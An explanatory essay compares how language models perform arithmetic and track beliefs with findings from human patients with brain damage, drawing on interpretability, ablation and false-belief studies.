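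When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. People who forget to carry also end up 10 too low, but only on sums that need a carry. GPT-J's answers were no more likely to be 10 too low on those sums than on others. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model reads the answer off the helix. Numbers that differ by 10 share a position on three of the four circles, so an answer that is off by 10 also gets a high score.

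### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that individual neurons each seemed to implement a simple rule of thumb. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each raises the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work in no particular order and none could solve the problem alone.

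About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When they set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero, accuracy on sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy further.

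These results show that the neurons matter for the sums their rules cover. They are weaker evidence that the rules are independent, because removing one part of a coordinated calculation could have the same effect. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves by looking at patterns of activity, so a neuron that fits one type may be doing something more specific.

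### Whether the two accounts conflict

A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but we would also expect to find such a neuron if the model represented numbers on a circle that repeats every 10 and we examined only one part of it. The disagreement is about whether the neurons work together.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues provide the best evidence on this so far in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the helix account fitted least well, questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than using the obvious method of moving six steps round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted total in more than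 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

The addition was traced to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The model uses many of the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting all 28 to zero reduced its accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

These neurons form groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron pushes the activity in a fixed direction on its group's circle, with a strength that depends on the two numbers. The pushes within a group add up to an arrow that points to the position of the sum. One neuron in the group for 5 multiplies two signals, one for starting hours that are multiples of five and one for numbers of hours to add that are one more than a multiple of five. This rule makes sense as part of the group, though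 it looks arbitrary by itself. Adding angles also requires such multiplication, although the neurons mixed the two inputs more thoroughly in ordinary sums.

Both accounts can be right about the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues describe what each neuron does alone, while the helix account describes what they do together. Two descriptions of the clock and pizza networks could likewise both be correct at different levels of detail. For small sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the results favour an organised procedure over a loose collection of rules. *Close enough?* (2026) also reports work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds, even in a model that reads "347" as a single token. Separate circuits are closer to column addition, and they also fit the circles, since the circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit.

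Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength to change its answers by editing the circles directly. They also studied only addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to it. In GPT-J, the helix described the activity that matters for multiplication and division less well than the activity that matters for addition, so the rules of thumb may explain multiplication and division better.

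### Whether a different procedure means less competence

Nikankin and colleagues contrast models' rules of thumb with the robust method that children learn, and Bie and colleagues conclude that models resort to error-prone strategies. These findings do not show that a system must add as people do to really add.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to assume that any substantial difference between a model's strategy and a human's is evidence that the model's strategy lacks generality, even when the model performs at least as well as people. Addition is their main example. A model with a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no person had ever used that algorithm, whereas a model that relied on a table of memorised sums would not, because it would fail on sums missing from the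 table.

Defenders of models are right that a difference from human methods proves nothing by itself. A pocket calculator also adds differently from people, and people trust its answers. But serious critics rarely argue from difference alone. Bie and colleagues base their conclusion on wrong answers, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that the rules of thumb do not give perfect accuracy. Both sides in effect judge a procedure by whether it works on a wide range of new sums.

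*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the circuit found by Feucht and colleagues passes this test. It treats the circuit as a general and reliable algorithm, and therefore as a reason to trust the model on unseen sums and credit it with understanding. The circuit is general in one respect, since the model uses it for months, hours and plain numbers. But Feucht and colleagues tested ordinary sums only with numbers from 1 to 100, so their results do not show that the circuit generalizes to longer numbers.

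### Longer numbers

Column addition works for numbers of any length because the same one-digit sums and carrying rule apply to every column. The largest of the circles, however, repeats every 100, so a model that uses them needs a further procedure to add numbers with many digits. It could treat each token as a column, but then it would have to carry from one token to the next.

Bie and colleagues tested seven setups built on models available in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 sums of two random numbers and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Newer models may do better.

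Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. It might treat 555,555 + 123,456 as 5,555,550 + 123,456.
- In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. It might begin the answer to 11 + 19 with a 2.

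People can make both mistakes, but GPT-5's pattern of errors looks different from theirs. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. A person adding in columns has no reason to find 21-digit numbers easier than 20-digit ones.

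The carry errors also cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10. Someone who forgets to carry should be about as likely to forget when a column adds up to 13 as when it adds up to 10. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it with some noise, which fits the models' errors better. A little noise makes no difference when a column adds up to 13, but it can push a sum of 9 or 10 across the threshold for carrying. This resembles the path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of a sum, which also fails if the estimate is slightly too far off.

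For some models, errors on close carries seemed independent of one another. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each close carry wrong, its chance of getting all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 15-digit sum has about three and a 75-digit sum about fifteen. If *p* were 2%, for example, a model would get every close carry right in 94% of 15-digit sums but only 74% of 75-digit sums. This pattern fit the results for Gemma 3 27B well and those for several other models roughly.

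A model with a general procedure could also show that decline, just as a person who made a slip in 2% of columns would do worse on longer sums. The locations of the errors are better evidence against a general procedure, because the patterns at 9 and 10 and at multiples of three suggest a procedure whose reliability depends on features of the numbers that column addition ignores. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the models' direct way of adding is competent on short numbers but less general than the method taught in schools.

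### Column addition in writing

Few people could add two 50-digit numbers without paper. Millière and Rathkopf similarly describe a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper, and they warn against treating every failure as a lack of competence. They also cite evidence that models use the intermediate steps they write down. A fair comparison would therefore match a model that answers immediately with a person adding mentally, and a model that writes out its steps with a person using paper.

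*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that, on ordinary addition, a single formula predicted how accuracy changed with length for two models but not for Gemini Pro, perhaps because that model used different procedures at different lengths. The researchers then told all three models to split each number into digits, work through the digits by a fixed procedure and write out each step. With these instructions, the formula also predicted Gemini Pro's accuracy. The models still made errors, but the result suggests that instructions can make a model use one procedure consistently.

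A network can also learn to carry without writing the steps out. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication came to represent the carry explicitly when its answers had a space before each digit. The model used the position of the space to compute the next digit and its incoming carry. The study suggests that large language models don't carry systematically because their training data never required it.

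Whether a model adds as people do depends partly on the prompt. If it answers 36 + 59 immediately and then says "I carried the 1," that description is false. The description can be true of the written steps if the model first writes out the columns and uses them to reach the answer, though it may still add 6 and 9 in a way that no person does.

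## Whether arithmetic separates from language and from memorised facts

A model might add by steps no person uses and still keep arithmetic separate from its other abilities, as the brain seems to. Studies of patients suggest two predictions for a model organised this way. Some people lose most of their grammar and can still calculate, so arithmetic should survive damage to the model's language abilities. Others lose their times tables but keep their sense of how large numbers are, or the reverse, so it should be possible to damage either of these in the model without the other. Researchers have tested the first prediction directly in models, but there is much less evidence on the second.

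### Three men who could calculate without grammar

The expression 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is a little like a sentence. Its result depends on the order and grouping of its parts, and one expression can contain another, as a sentence can contain a clause. Some theorists have therefore suggested that people use grammar to do mathematics. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this idea with three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia after large lesions in the left hemisphere.

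The researchers tested grammar with sentences that still make sense when the nouns are swapped. A patient heard or read "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. Subtraction depends on order in a similar way, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
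| Spoken sentences matched to pictures (of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences matched to pictures (of 100, chance 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Expressions with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

None of the men understood the sentences better than chance, but all three solved most of the bracketed expressions. Only 7 of their 52 errors came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right, which turns 36 ÷ (3 × 2) into 24 instead of 6. S.A. and S.O. also had trouble with number words. S.O. always wrote the correct digits for a quantity but wrote the correct word only 14% of the time, so he was probably not calculating by saying numbers to himself.

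Varley and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Grammar and arithmetic may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they may share one that the lesions had cut off from language but not from numbers. The men had also kept some language. They understood many single words, and S.O. correctly judged 35 of 40 written sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The result also does not show that a child could learn arithmetic without language.

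Their pattern is possible but not typical. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026), four participants did well on most number tasks, while two with Broca's aphasia had severe difficulty. As with reasoning, patients who keep the ability are more informative than those who lose it.

### Circuits for calculating and for grammar

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for the same separation in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They found and compared circuits much as Hanna and colleagues did. For each task, they used 500 pairs of inputs and kept the top 2.5% of connections as that task's circuit.

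Their main contribution is a set of controls for explanations that have nothing to do with calculating:

- **Digits against number words.** The model calculates "2 * 1 + 3" or "two times one plus three". If the circuit depends on the symbols, the two versions should have different circuits.
- **Calculating against spelling out.** The model reads the same expression but only rewrites it in words. If the circuit depends on what the model reads, this circuit should match the one for calculating.
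- **Parsing an expression against parsing a sentence.** The model names the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, or the main word of the smallest phrase in "many students study". If language and arithmetic share machinery for structure, each circuit should be able to do the other's task.

They compared these tasks with three that involve only language: making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a category, as in "roses, and other flowers". The table below shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task it was tested on. The scores measure faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

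| Circuit for | Calculating, digits | Calculating, words | Spelling out | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculating, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
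| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models they studied have largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic. The circuits for calculating with digits and with words are nearly interchangeable, so the notation matters little, but neither circuit works for verb agreement. Circuits for different tasks generally shared few connections. The overlap was greatest between the two calculation circuits, and between the circuits for converting expressions from digits to words and from words to digits.

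The separation is much cleaner in one direction than in the other. The circuit for calculating recovers almost nothing on the three language tasks (between −0.01 and 0.07), but the circuits for those tasks recover between 0.23 and 0.29 on calculating, which is 40% to 50% of what the calculating circuit achieves. The circuit for naming categories even recovers more on sums (0.29) than on verb agreement (0.07) or pronouns (0.08), although those tasks are supposed to be related to naming categories. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar, with the language circuits recovering 0.17 to 0.34 on calculating. In Gemma 2 2B, they recover less than 0.1, but that model got only 67% of the sums right.

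The way the researchers built the pairs may explain some of this asymmetry. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" differ in a single detail, so a circuit has to carry that detail to score above zero. For arithmetic, the researchers replaced the whole expression, for example pairing 2 * 12 + 3 with 13 − 4 + 9. Any circuit that carries a little information about the numbers could make the model more likely to give the right answer. Kisako and colleagues themselves suggest that some connections carry information for many different tasks.

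The spelling control is also weaker than it looks, because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. In "two times one plus three", that token is the name of the first number. The spelling circuit still recovers 0.48 on calculating, which is 80% of what the calculating circuit recovers. When they instead added connections until each circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks and arithmetic separated more clearly from language. The 2.5% cut-off had probably given the easy spelling task more connections than it needed.

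The parsing comparison is the closest to Varley and colleagues' question, but it tests something different. Their patients failed to work out who killed whom. The models had to identify "the head word of the lowest constituent", a linguistics question that many fluent speakers could not answer. The arithmetic expressions contained no brackets, so a model could find the first step by looking for the multiplication sign. The lack of transfer therefore shows that two rather artificial skills use different circuits. A study that matched the patients' tests would compare sentences like the one about the lion with expressions like 36 ÷ (3 × 2).

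The circuit for parsing an expression also recovers only 0.24 on calculating. A person calculating 6 + 2 × 5 has to decide what to multiply before adding. Kisako and colleagues suspect the models skip this step and combine several terms at once, which would fit the rules of thumb Nikankin and colleagues described.

### Removing mathematics and sparing the rest

Damaging a model resembles a stroke more closely than finding a circuit in it does. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the mathematical ability of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters while leaving their other abilities intact.

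They scored every weight in a model by multiplying its size by the strength of the activity reaching it, and added up the scores over a set of mathematical word problems. They did the same with questions on reading or general knowledge. They then set to zero the weights that scored near the top for mathematics but not for the other questions.

The models could no longer solve the word problems, but their scores on reading and general knowledge fell only about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of random weights. If the researchers skipped the discarding step, the models lost the other abilities too. Many of the weights that matter most for word problems therefore also matter for reading. The specifically mathematical weights, those left after the discarding step, were spread roughly evenly through the layers.

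Christ and colleagues also strengthened the mathematical weights, a test that stroke cases cannot provide. Multiplying these weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised performance on the word problems by 4% to 17% with little change in the other scores. Scaling up random weights also helped, but inconsistently.

The selection partly guarantees the result, because the method removes only weights that looked unimportant for the other tests. The researchers reduced this problem by using only one of those tests to filter the weights, then measuring performance on both. They also tried eight cut-offs, from 0.01% to 15% of the weights, and reported the one that worked best.

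A bigger difficulty is that the tests make different demands. To solve a word problem, the model had to write out a chain of steps in which one wrong token could spoil the answer, while the reading and knowledge questions were multiple-choice. Damage that made long answers slightly less reliable could therefore look like damage to mathematical ability. Even if the damage is specific to mathematics, this is only a single dissociation. Word problems also require both planning and arithmetic, and the scores do not show which the model lost. The 46-task study provides better evidence for the other half of a double dissociation than this experiment does, because damaging language neurons there left formal reasoning almost untouched.

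### Losing the tables or losing the quantities

In people, arithmetic itself can break in at least two ways. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, recounts two cases that he and Laurent Cohen had described in 1997:

- One patient had a stroke deep in the left hemisphere and could no longer recall facts such as 3 × 3. The alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers had gone as well. But the patient could still say which of two numbers was larger or which numbers were close together, and could do simple additions and subtractions.
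- The other had Gerstmann's syndrome, a group of symptoms that typically follows damage to the left parietal lobe. He could read numbers aloud and still knew 2 + 2 and 3 × 3. But he got 75% of simple subtractions wrong, answering 7 to 6 − 3, and made errors in 16% of comparisons between two numbers. Asked for the number halfway between two others, he was wrong 78% of the time, and once placed 3 in the middle of 4 and 8.

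The second patient could still find the midpoint between two letters, weekdays, months or musical notes, so his problem was specific to numbers.

Dehaene and Cohen explain the cases with their triple-code model, in which the brain represents a number as digits, as words and as a quantity. A person can solve 3 × 3 by turning it into words and completing the phrase from memory. Schools seldom drill subtraction tables, so people usually have to solve 9 − 2 by manipulating quantities. The quantity code is approximate. People take longer to decide that 59 is smaller than 65 than to decide that 51 is, although comparing the first digits is enough in both cases.

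This theory predicts that certain deficits occur together. *Approximate quantities and exact number words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) tested the prediction with two more patients. BRI, who had semantic dementia, got 78% of simple multiplications wrong but only 17% of subtractions. In most of her multiplication errors she gave the sum instead, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. As the theory predicts, she could still approximate and handle quantities shown as dots. LEC, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, was worse at subtraction than at multiplication. She was very slow at approximating and had trouble comparing numbers, whether shown as digits or dots.

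LEC's trouble comparing groups of dots is the most persuasive evidence, because someone who had merely forgotten subtraction should still be able to see which of two groups is larger. LEC also scored worse on subtraction than on multiplication. This cannot be because subtraction is harder, since healthy people made more errors on multiplication.

The three men with aphasia are evidence against the other half of the theory, that people store times tables as words. Severe aphasia should then damage those facts, yet all three men answered every question from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables. They were also much faster on familiar tables than on new ones such as the 13 times table, so they still had stored facts. Varley and colleagues suggest that people may store these facts as digits. The split between facts and quantities seems better supported than the claim that the facts are verbal. *The componential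 nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) cites many other patients who had lost some of their arithmetic facts, procedures or conceptual understanding but kept others.

### What forgetting does to a model's arithmetic

A model's closest equivalent to nursery rhymes and prayers is text it can recite word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed much of this ability from OLMo-2 7B and then measured which other abilities had declined.

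The researchers used curvature to find the weights involved in recitation. Curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights shift slightly in a particular direction. A shift in a direction that thousands of different texts depend on raises the average error a lot, while a shift in a direction that only helps the model recite one passage ruins its recitation of that passage but barely affects the average.

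To estimate this, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and split each weight matrix into simple components. Each component reads one pattern of incoming activity and writes one pattern of output. Its estimated curvature is

curvature = *μ* × *λ*,

where *μ* is the average squared strength of the input pattern in ordinary text and *λ* is the average squared sensitivity of the model's error to the output pattern. A component scores low if text seldom activates it or if its output seldom matters. In three late layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest scores until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

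| Kind of test | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still reason and find answers in a text it was given, but it recalled fewer facts and calculated less accurately. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This is one chosen example, but it separates the reasoning from the arithmetic, which the scores of Christ and colleagues could not do. The model's score on a set of difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while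 its score on computer science questions in the same collection stayed at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums themselves, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Their method cannot easily distinguish these explanations because it removes whatever the model seldom uses on ordinary text. Even a general procedure for adding would score low if most text contains no sums. Feucht and colleagues traced such a procedure to 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can carry one out with very few parts.

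The edited model only partly resembles the patient who lost multiplication facts along with rhymes and prayers. That patient could still do simple additions and subtractions, but one of the tests on which the model did much worse contained only such problems. The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Arithmetic may just be the more fragile task, since a small loss of precision might turn 260 into 220 without affecting a choice between "true" and "false". Merullo and colleagues did not report an edit that impaired logic but left arithmetic intact.

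After the edit, the model's accuracy barely fell on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. This suggests a similar test for arithmetic. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears in it. If the model stores sums as it stores facts, the edit should reduce accuracy most on rare sums. If it uses one procedure for all sums, frequency should matter much less.

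### A test for a sense of quantity

None of these experiments shows whether a model has anything like the system that LEC lost. A model might confuse 8 and 9 more often than 5 and 9, as people do, but almost any slightly noisy way of storing numbers would produce that pattern. The patients' impairments provide a better test because researchers can use them to predict which abilities should fail together.

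An experimenter could ablate the neurons that matter most when a model identifies the larger of two numbers. If those neurons belong to a general sense of quantity, the model should also get worse at finding midpoints, estimating sums and subtracting, but not at reciting times tables or the alphabet. Ablating the neurons that matter most for times tables should impair recitation and spare the quantity tasks. The model would need to be about equally accurate on all the tasks before ablation, and the experimenter would have to allow for how often each kind of problem appears in the training text. A model that accepts images could also be tested on comparing the number of dots in two groups. A text-only model could be tested on comparing how many times two words occur in a jumbled list, although it might do this by counting.

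One candidate for such a system is the path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of a sum, while the path that looks up 6 + 9 to find the last digit resembles a store of facts. The model combines both paths on a single sum, whereas Dehaene describes two routes in people that can each solve a problem alone. Damage to the size path should make the model answer 85 or 105 to 36 + 59. If the damage also made the model misjudge which of two numbers is larger, the path would be used for more than addition.

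The boundaries around arithmetic may still differ between humans and language models. Dehaene's patient could find the month midway between two others but couldn't do the same with numbers. Llama 3.1 8B uses many of the same neurons to count forward through the months as it does for ordinary sums, so damaging those neurons would probably impair both.

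## Whether models track beliefs as people do

To predict what people will do, one often has to consider what they believe rather than what is true. Psychologists test this ability, a central part of theory of mind, with the false-belief task. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Participants then have to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns.

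Sally will look for her marble in the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved it to the box. Typical four-year-olds usually answer correctly, while three-year-olds commonly choose the box (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007, *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*).

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who ignored Sally and said where the marble was would also answer "the basket". But a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the child may not understand beliefs, or may have misunderstood the question, forgotten part of the story, or been unable to ignore the marble's real location. The same uncertainty arises with brain-damaged adults and with language models.

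### Belief reasoning without grammar

The sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true even if the marble is somewhere else. Sentences like this let people report a belief without endorsing it, and studies of children have linked this kind of grammar to theory of mind. If adults also needed this grammar to reason about beliefs, those who lost it should fail the false-belief task.

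Some people who have lost much of their grammar can still reason about beliefs. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported one such patient in 2000, and a second case followed in 2001. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a third patient, PH, who had trouble even with the kinds of clause most closely tied to theory of mind in children. He performed almost perfectly on the standard false-belief task. He also did well on a harder nonverbal task, in which he had to work out what one person believed about another's belief.

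These patients had all learned to speak long before they were injured. Saxe (2018) therefore suggests in *Theory of mind neural basis* that children may need language to form the concepts of belief and desire, but adults who have those concepts can use them without it. Models show a similar separation in one respect, since ablating the language neurons in the 46-task study barely affected other kinds of reasoning. But a model learns about beliefs only from text, so it cannot have acquired these concepts independently of language, and neither did PH.

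### Beliefs and photographs

In *The left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief* (2004), Samson, Apperly and colleagues tested three patients with the opposite problem: PF, DB and RH. Strokes had damaged the area where their left temporal and parietal lobes meet. Two had aphasia, so the researchers made a version of the task with silent videos.

In each video, a man hides a green object in one of two identical boxes. A woman sees which box he uses, but the viewer does not. She leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she comes back and points to where she last saw the object. Viewers who realise that she is mistaken will choose the other box. They can find the object only by working out that the woman is wrong, so they don't have to ignore any prior knowledge of where it really is.

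None of the three patients answered correctly on at least 10 of the 12 videos, the threshold for scoring above chance. Yet they made no mistakes on two sets of control videos. In one, the woman pointed before she left, so the patients had to remember her clue and update it when the man swapped the boxes. In the other, the patients saw the man move the object, so they had to ignore where the woman pointed. PF also correctly answered every question about what would have happened in a story if events had gone differently. Samson and colleagues concluded that the left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for inferring what someone else believes.

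To test whether the problem is specific to beliefs, Apperly and colleagues made a second set of videos using a photograph, which can also show the world as it no longer is. A woman photographs the inside of the open boxes, a man swaps the boxes, and he then shows the viewer the photograph. If the object is on the left in the photograph, it must now be on the right. The researchers gave this task to the three patients and to eight others, including PH, who had damage in various places.

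All seven patients who had failed the belief tasks, including PF, DB and RH, also failed the photograph tasks. All four who had passed the belief tasks passed the photograph tasks too. The three patients with damage to the temporo-parietal junction still did well on the new control videos, making no more than two errors on any set. Their difficulty was therefore fairly specific, but it extended beyond reasoning about minds. They may have lost a general ability to relate a misleading representation to the world. Alternatively, people may have machinery that evolved for beliefs and also use it for photographs.

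The location of the damage also did not fully predict who would fail. MH had damage to two of the same regions as PF, the left angular and supramarginal gyri, but passed both tasks. PF's lesion also extended into the superior temporal gyrus, which may explain the difference, although PH had damage there too and passed.

Brain imaging results seem to conflict with this finding, because the temporo-parietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast to find theory of mind units in models. One explanation for the conflict is that the older photograph tasks were too easy. Josef Perner pointed out in 1995 that such a photograph is a true record of the past, so a person asked where the marble is *in the photograph* only has to remember the earlier scene. In Apperly and colleagues' version, the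 photograph is a clue to where the object is now. The side of the brain may also matter, because imaging suggests that the right temporo-parietal junction is more specialised for mental states than the left, where these three patients had their damage. Researchers may still find a patient who fails with beliefs but passes with photographs.

### Noticing a belief and ignoring one's own

Belief reasoning can also break down in more than one way. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two women, IM and KV, whose shared damage was mostly at the back of the left temporo-parietal junction. Each scored 0 out of 12 when asked to find the object in the swapped-box videos. Someone guessing would do that about once in 4,000 attempts, so they must have been trusting the clue from the woman in the videos every time.

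Yet when they knew where the object was and had to say which box the woman would open first, IM scored 11 out of 12 and KV scored 12. In a second pair of tasks, they did badly when they had to use a neighbour's mistaken clue to work out what was in a box, but got everything right when asked what the neighbour thought was in it. Biervoye and colleagues conclude that IM and KV could reason about beliefs but did so only when something directed their attention to the other person. They also note that IM and KV never saw the object in the tasks they failed, so they could not have said exactly what the other person believed.

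*Domain-specificity and theory of mind* (Apperly, Samson and Humphreys, 2005) discusses a man with the reverse problem. WBA, who had damage to his right frontal and temporal lobes, could find the object when he did not know its location in advance, but when he did know, he could not reliably predict what someone with a false belief would do. He also had trouble setting aside his own desires and view of a scene. This suggests that he could infer beliefs but could not suppress his own perspective.

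Together, these cases are a double dissociation within belief reasoning, which seems to involve at least two abilities, noticing that someone else's view matters and setting aside one's own knowledge. A prompt such as "Where will Sally look?" already indicates that Sally's view matters. Most tests of models use such prompts, so even a perfect score is little evidence that a model would take a mistaken belief into account without being asked. PF's problem was more severe than IM's and KV's, because she also failed when Samson and colleagues asked her directly what a character in a story thought.

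### How well models do now

In a paper first circulated in 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind had begun to emerge in language models. Tomer Ullman replied that GPT-3 passed the standard tasks but failed when he altered them in ways that seem trivial to people. Several studies in 2024, including one by Strachan and colleagues, found that models could solve some theory of mind tasks, while other studies continued to find weaknesses.

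The standard tasks are now easy for models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, which they ran with and without written reasoning before the answer. All got full marks on stories like the one about Sally, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on stories about what one character believes another believes.

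De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the models could have seen his originals in training. They tested seven kinds of alteration, with two questions for each. On five of the seven, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it mentioned that he had packed the box himself and changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps models find solutions already within their reach, and does not give them a new way to think about minds. They compared only one model with and without reasoning, so this interpretation is plausible but not well established.

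Nearly every model failed on the other two alterations. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Since the flower is on the suitcase and not inside it, Adu should see it as soon as he comes home. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Only GPT-5 scored above zero on either alteration, getting half marks on the stories about transparent containers.

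De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find such stories easy because they can picture the scene, whereas a model has to work out from the words what Adu would see. Another explanation is that the models recognised the type of story and gave its usual answer. De Haan and colleagues think this unlikely, because recognising the type would not explain improvements on other theory of mind tests. But some figures they reproduce for older models fit it rather well:

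| Model | Questions about false beliefs | Questions about true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no separate reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 99.5% | 28.5% |

These are scores on reworded versions of Sally-Anne stories. A model that assumes characters are usually mistaken would do well on the first column and badly on the second. This is why Samson and colleagues included videos in which the woman's clue was correct. Newer models may not have this problem, but a test with only false beliefs could not show that.

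### How a model looks up what a character believes

Scores like these do not show how a model reaches its answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced the steps Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes to answer questions about short stories, each with two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The researchers instructed the model to answer "unknown" if the character could not know.

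The model has to link Carla, the cup and the coffee, then retrieve the coffee to answer the question. Prakash and colleagues call this method a lookback. The model puts one copy of a marker beside information it may need and another where it will need that information. An attention head at the second place can then find the matching marker and bring the information forward.

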